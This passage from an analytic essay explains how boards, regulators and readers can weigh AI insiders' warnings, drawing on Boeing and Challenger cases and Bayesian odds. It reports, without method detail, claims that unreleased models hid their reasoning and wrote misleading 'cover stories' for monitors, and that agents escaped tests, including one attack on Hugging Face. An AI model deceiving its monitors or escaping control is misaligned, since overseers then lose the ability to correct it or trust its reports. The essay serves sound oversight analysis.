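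A recorder should therefore enter the part or process that the person described, rather than the whole product. Pierson warned about rushed, disorderly work on the production line, which does not clearly match the causes of the crashes. A less famous email is a closer match. In December 2015, almost three years before the first crash, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Nobody would have recorded this short technical question as dissent at the time, and congressional investigators published it only after the crashes.

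Pierson's warning fits a later accident better. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 Max 9 in flight over Oregon, and everyone survived. American investigators found that workers at Renton had removed the panel for a repair and that nobody had put back the bolts holding it in place. Pierson had feared this kind of error, but the accident came five and a half years after his email. Almost any large factory will eventually have some defect that matches a complaint about rushed work, so the match is modest evidence of foresight.

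### What carries over to AI companies

The research supports studying what AI companies' staff write about their ordinary work, as well as their resignation letters. An engineer who mentions that nobody has time to read the test logs may give better evidence than a colleague who says the company has lost its way. But a review index like Campbell and Shang's would be hard to build for frontier AI, because theirs used data from thousands of companies and improved predictions by less than two percentage points, which is too small an improvement to detect with five companies.

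AI companies also change quickly. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and engineers could inspect the used boosters after each flight. AI companies replace their main models and many of the tools around them every few months. A complaint about how OpenAI monitored GPT-4o may be little help in judging how it monitors Astra, but a complaint about managers' priorities may stay relevant as long as those managers stay.

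Researchers who study injuries and fraud can use official definitions and records, although these are incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that employees leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported. "AI safety failure" has no agreed definition, and companies still choose whether to disclose many of their incidents. A company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them could therefore appear to have more failures than a less safe company.

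Vaughan's account of repeated, tolerated damage may apply to AI agents that escape from tests. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff let a test continue despite signs of misbehaviour, then restarted testing after fixing one flaw. NASA similarly kept flying with eroded seals, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff had come to regard such misbehaviour as normal. Investigators could check by comparing how staff responded to similar alerts over the previous year.

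Boisjoly could point to damaged rings and explain what would happen if the damage got worse. Engineers who warn about agents escaping now have comparable evidence, because agents have escaped several times and companies have kept some of the logs. People who warn that a future AI system could kill everyone have no earlier case to examine. The studies of fraud, lawsuits and injuries don't help us judge their warnings either, because they measure how often familiar kinds of failure happen.

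## Weighing a new resignation or leak

When a new warning appears, readers usually have one side's account and no outcome to check it against. They can still decide how much it should change their minds, and they should write that decision down the same day, before hindsight affects it. Seven questions cover most of what they need, in this order:

1. What exactly does the person claim, and could it turn out to be false?
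2. Did the person have access to the facts?
3. Is there a document that predates the outcome?
4. Do other people confirm the claim independently?
5. What did speaking cost the person, or gain them?
6. What does the company say, and does its reply answer the claim?
7. What period would count as a test?

The original letter or article is a better source for the claim than headlines, which often exaggerate. A claim deserves more weight if it names a system, a weakness and a harm. Mrinank Sharma's farewell letter to Anthropic, which Landymore called "painfully devoid of specifics", names none of these. An inspector would know where to look after reading "our test agents share a password with live systems" but not after reading "The world is in peril", though people often judge a warning by how frightening it sounds.

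A source's access to the relevant work matters more than their fame. An unknown contractor who watched last month's tests may know more about them than a celebrated scientist. Even insiders have access to only some subjects. Jacob Coxon's work on pretraining probably showed him how fast models were improving, but not necessarily how securely other teams tested them.

Someone who says they warned their managers in the spring should be able to point to a message from that time. An exact quotation from a dated email is much stronger evidence than a recollection, even a sincere one. A public warning is already dated, but authors can revise web pages, so it helps to save a copy.

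Two engineers who saw different tests corroborate each other better than ten who read the same memo. What colleagues are confirming also matters. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, had "shockingly confirmed" Coxon's comments. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, and he shares the fear, but he added that he thought the risk from present models was low. His agreement shows that the belief is common there, but not that it is correct. A warning's popularity is even weaker evidence that it is correct. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), and hardly any of those people could have known whether he was right.

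A person who gave up a lot to speak, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, is probably sincere but may still be wrong. Someone may also gain from speaking. Landymore notes that some resignation letters advertise the person leaving or their next start-up, and The Times of Israel mentions sceptics who think talk of catastrophe helps AI companies make their products seem all-powerful. But people with something to gain can be right, so motives are a reason to look harder at the evidence but can't replace it.

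It helps to compare the company's reply with the claim line by line. A denial of the particular fact, backed by records, should lower the warning's weight, and a partial admission should raise it. A statement that the company takes safety seriously should do neither. Where the company made the statement also matters. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, complains that no outsider can verify the company's six-week delay in training its next model. But it accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in a document filed on 26 October before selling shares, and a false statement in that document carries legal risk.

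The last step is to set the test period, which is twelve months by default unless the warning gives its own deadline. Company promises need a test period too. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. His promise includes a date, but Anthropic alone decides what is satisfactory.

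### Turning the answers into a number

The answers help a reader choose a likelihood ratio for the warning. The reader then divides the chance of a failure by the chance of no failure to get the odds, and multiplies the odds by the ratio. Dividing the result by one plus itself gives the updated probability.

Suppose a company has a 20% chance of a safety failure in the next three months. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The invented table of 60 company-quarters gave a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, so the new odds are 0.25 × 2.7 = 0.675, and the new probability is 0.675 / 1.675, or about 40%. The warning doubles the estimated risk, but the company is still more likely than not to avoid a failure. A vague letter might have a ratio of 1.05, which would raise the estimate from 20% to only 21%.

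A rare event can remain unlikely even after a good warning. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1%, and a warning is 10 times as likely to appear when a disaster is coming as when one isn't. The warning raises the chance to only about 9%. Directors may still reasonably spend a lot of money to avoid a 9% chance of disaster, because the decision to act depends on the possible harm and the cost of precautions as well as on the probability.

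A reader can easily overcount evidence by multiplying ratios that aren't independent. If three employees give independent warnings, each with a ratio of 2.7, the 20% chance rises to about 83%. If all three are repeating the same test report, they count as one warning and the chance rises only to 40%. A reader also shouldn't give each of the seven questions its own ratio and multiply them, because the answers are related. An engineer with good access, for example, is more likely to describe the weakness precisely and to have a dated email about it.

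### The Axios report

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many staff no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The headline on the page, "models too powerful to ever release", goes further than these accounts.

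The most useful claims concern what happened in tests. The sources said that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The claim about hidden reasoning and cover stories describes a specific weakness, and test records could disprove it. But Mills names none of the models, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released by early December, was among those that worried her sources.

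A source "familiar with the internal debates" may have run the tests or only heard colleagues arguing about them. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small share of the companies' staff. More than 1,300 employees had signed the July letter on slowing AI development, so a reporter could probably have found two dozen worried people whatever the models had done, which keeps the likelihood ratio down.

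The sources took some risk, since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before over their handling of information. Anonymity reduced that risk, but it prevents readers from checking the sources' jobs or motives. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* collected reactions that add no evidence, including one commentator's claim that a "cognitive nuclear bomb" was near. Congressman Greg Casar asked to hear directly from the employees, whose testimony could add evidence because they could explain which tests they had seen.

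OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed a model's pretraining to improve security. In the statements Mills quotes, neither company addressed whether its models hide their reasoning. Anthropic's delay doesn't show whether they do, because it concerns a model that the company had not yet trained.

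Six days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* came closer to an answer. It acknowledges that models "have become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable", and proposes that companies show they can still monitor their models before making them more powerful. This acknowledgement supports the sources' general point, but not their claim that models deceive the people watching them. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release until its filters against misuse improve. Those filters are meant to stop harmful customers, which is a different problem from a model that evades control.

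Suppose a reader already thought there was a 10% chance that, within a year, one of these models would hide its reasoning and take an unauthorised action affecting outsiders. A ratio of two seems reasonable for this report and would raise that chance to about 18%. The 10% should already account for the Hugging Face attack, so the reader shouldn't count it again because Mills mentions it.

A warning should count as a hit only if a model hides or disguises its reasoning as well as taking the unauthorised action. Agents broke out of tests so often in 2026 that another escape would prove little about these sources. Failures in models that the companies use only internally should count too, because a research prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If a company shelves a model and its records give this weakness as the reason, the predicted failure counts as prevented.

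### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, criticises Anthropic's strategy more than its safeguards. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He left about three months before writing the letter. His website dates it to 26 November, with an update on 1 December, when the press began to report it. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology site, he complains that an essay by Amodei gave only one sentence to a disclosure OpenAI had made on 22 November. He apparently means the essay of 30 November. If so, at least that passage comes from the update, which makes 1 December the safer date to record.

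Zarkesh argues that people who believe Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors find it easy to justify keeping it ahead. He thinks the company has sped up the AI race, pushed OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself, and helped Chinese developers, who learn from its models' outputs. He also says its "dogmatic and hawkish" views of competitors and China have hampered cooperation. But he gives it a great deal of credit for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next model and moving researchers to safety work.

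Zarkesh's central claim can't be proven false, because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic. Some of his other claims can be checked but aren't new. For example, Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but the public had known that since February. He was well placed to hear how his colleagues justified their decisions. He has less direct knowledge of how OpenAI and Google reacted to Anthropic, although he has had hundreds of conversations since leaving, some with employees of other AI companies.

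He admits that work he was proud of may have made the world worse, an uncomfortable admission that suggests he means it. He also thinks motivated reasoning keeps Anthropic's staff from questioning the company. Motivated reasoning could affect him too, since someone who has resigned has a reason to conclude that resigning was right.

Anthropic declined to comment, according to Business Insider, as cited in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). That is neither an admission nor a rebuttal. Amodei had offered a partial answer the day before the update, when he argued, according to InfoCom, that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. If so, laws would be safer than the trust between companies that Zarkesh wants.

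The letter's likelihood ratio for a safety failure in the next few months is close to one. A reader who put the chance of such a failure at 20% before reading the letter should stay near 20%, even if they find his criticism persuasive.

Later events could test one worry in the letter. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will struggle to trust its competitors, or to support a rule that would make it lose its position. In November OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, and proposed using that measure to set shared limits. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed the measure too, but that he wants limits set by law, whereas OpenAI wants companies to agree on them.

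If Anthropic rejects a shared limit, its motive may be unclear. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. Zarkesh himself expects reasonable objections to almost any mechanism. A refusal would therefore support him only modestly, and it would count as a policy decision rather than a safety failure.

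| Warning | What would count as a hit | What would count as a false alarm | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios report | A model unreleased on 24 November 2026 hides or disguises its reasoning and takes an unauthorised action that affects outsiders | At least one such model has been on general release for six months, and no such incident is known | Incident by 24 November 2027; final count a year later, to allow for late disclosure |
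| Zarkesh's letter (policy only) | OpenAI and another frontier company adopt a shared limit on training, offer Anthropic the same terms, and Anthropic refuses | Anthropic accepts a shared limit with OpenAI that holds back one of its own models | 1 December 2027 |

Zarkesh's prediction stays undecided if nobody offers Anthropic a shared limit by December 2027. The Axios warning also stays undecided if there is no hit and neither company puts one of these models on general release by late May 2027, unless records show that a company held one back because of the weakness.

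### What a board or regulator can ask for

Directors can ask managers for figures that outsiders never see, and so can a regulator with the legal power to demand them. After the Axios report, they could ask how many people had tested each unreleased model and how many had advised against releasing it. If nine of 12 testers had advised against release, that would be far more worrying than nine anxious people in a company of thousands.

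They should also ask for the number of internal safety reports each quarter, including uneventful quarters, sorted by subject and by what managers did about them. They should read a sample of the reports too, since the number may rise simply because staff have come to trust the reporting channel. In a small team, people could work out from the figures who complained, so someone independent of management should keep the names.

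A company should report both how long staff waited for an answer and how long they waited for a fix, because a quick answer can be a dismissal. By Shane Jones's account, Microsoft closed his report about DALL-E 3 on the day he made it. Averages can also hide slow cases. Suppose a company answers 34 of 40 reports within three days but takes seven weeks to answer the other six, all about test environments. The typical wait looks excellent, but those six are the reports a director most needs to read.

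Exit interviews can reveal concerns that people never made public. Landymore reports that Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI quietly after accusing the company, in an internal message, of turning his team into a propaganda arm. A director can ask to see such a message and find out who replied, while outsiders learn of it only if it leaks.

The company should ask everyone who leaves, whether or not they worked on safety, what they reported, what happened next, which checks only they carried out, and who does those checks now. The interviewer should come from outside the person's management chain. Some people will be guarded while they need a reference or hold shares, so the questions are worth asking again six months later.

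An outside evaluator could do some of this work. WPXI reports that Anthropic has already let METR review internal data and interview staff, though METR's published estimate was about the speed of the company's AI development. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has begun to assess the risks of training and using models internally. A director could compare those assessments with what the models' testers wrote at the time.
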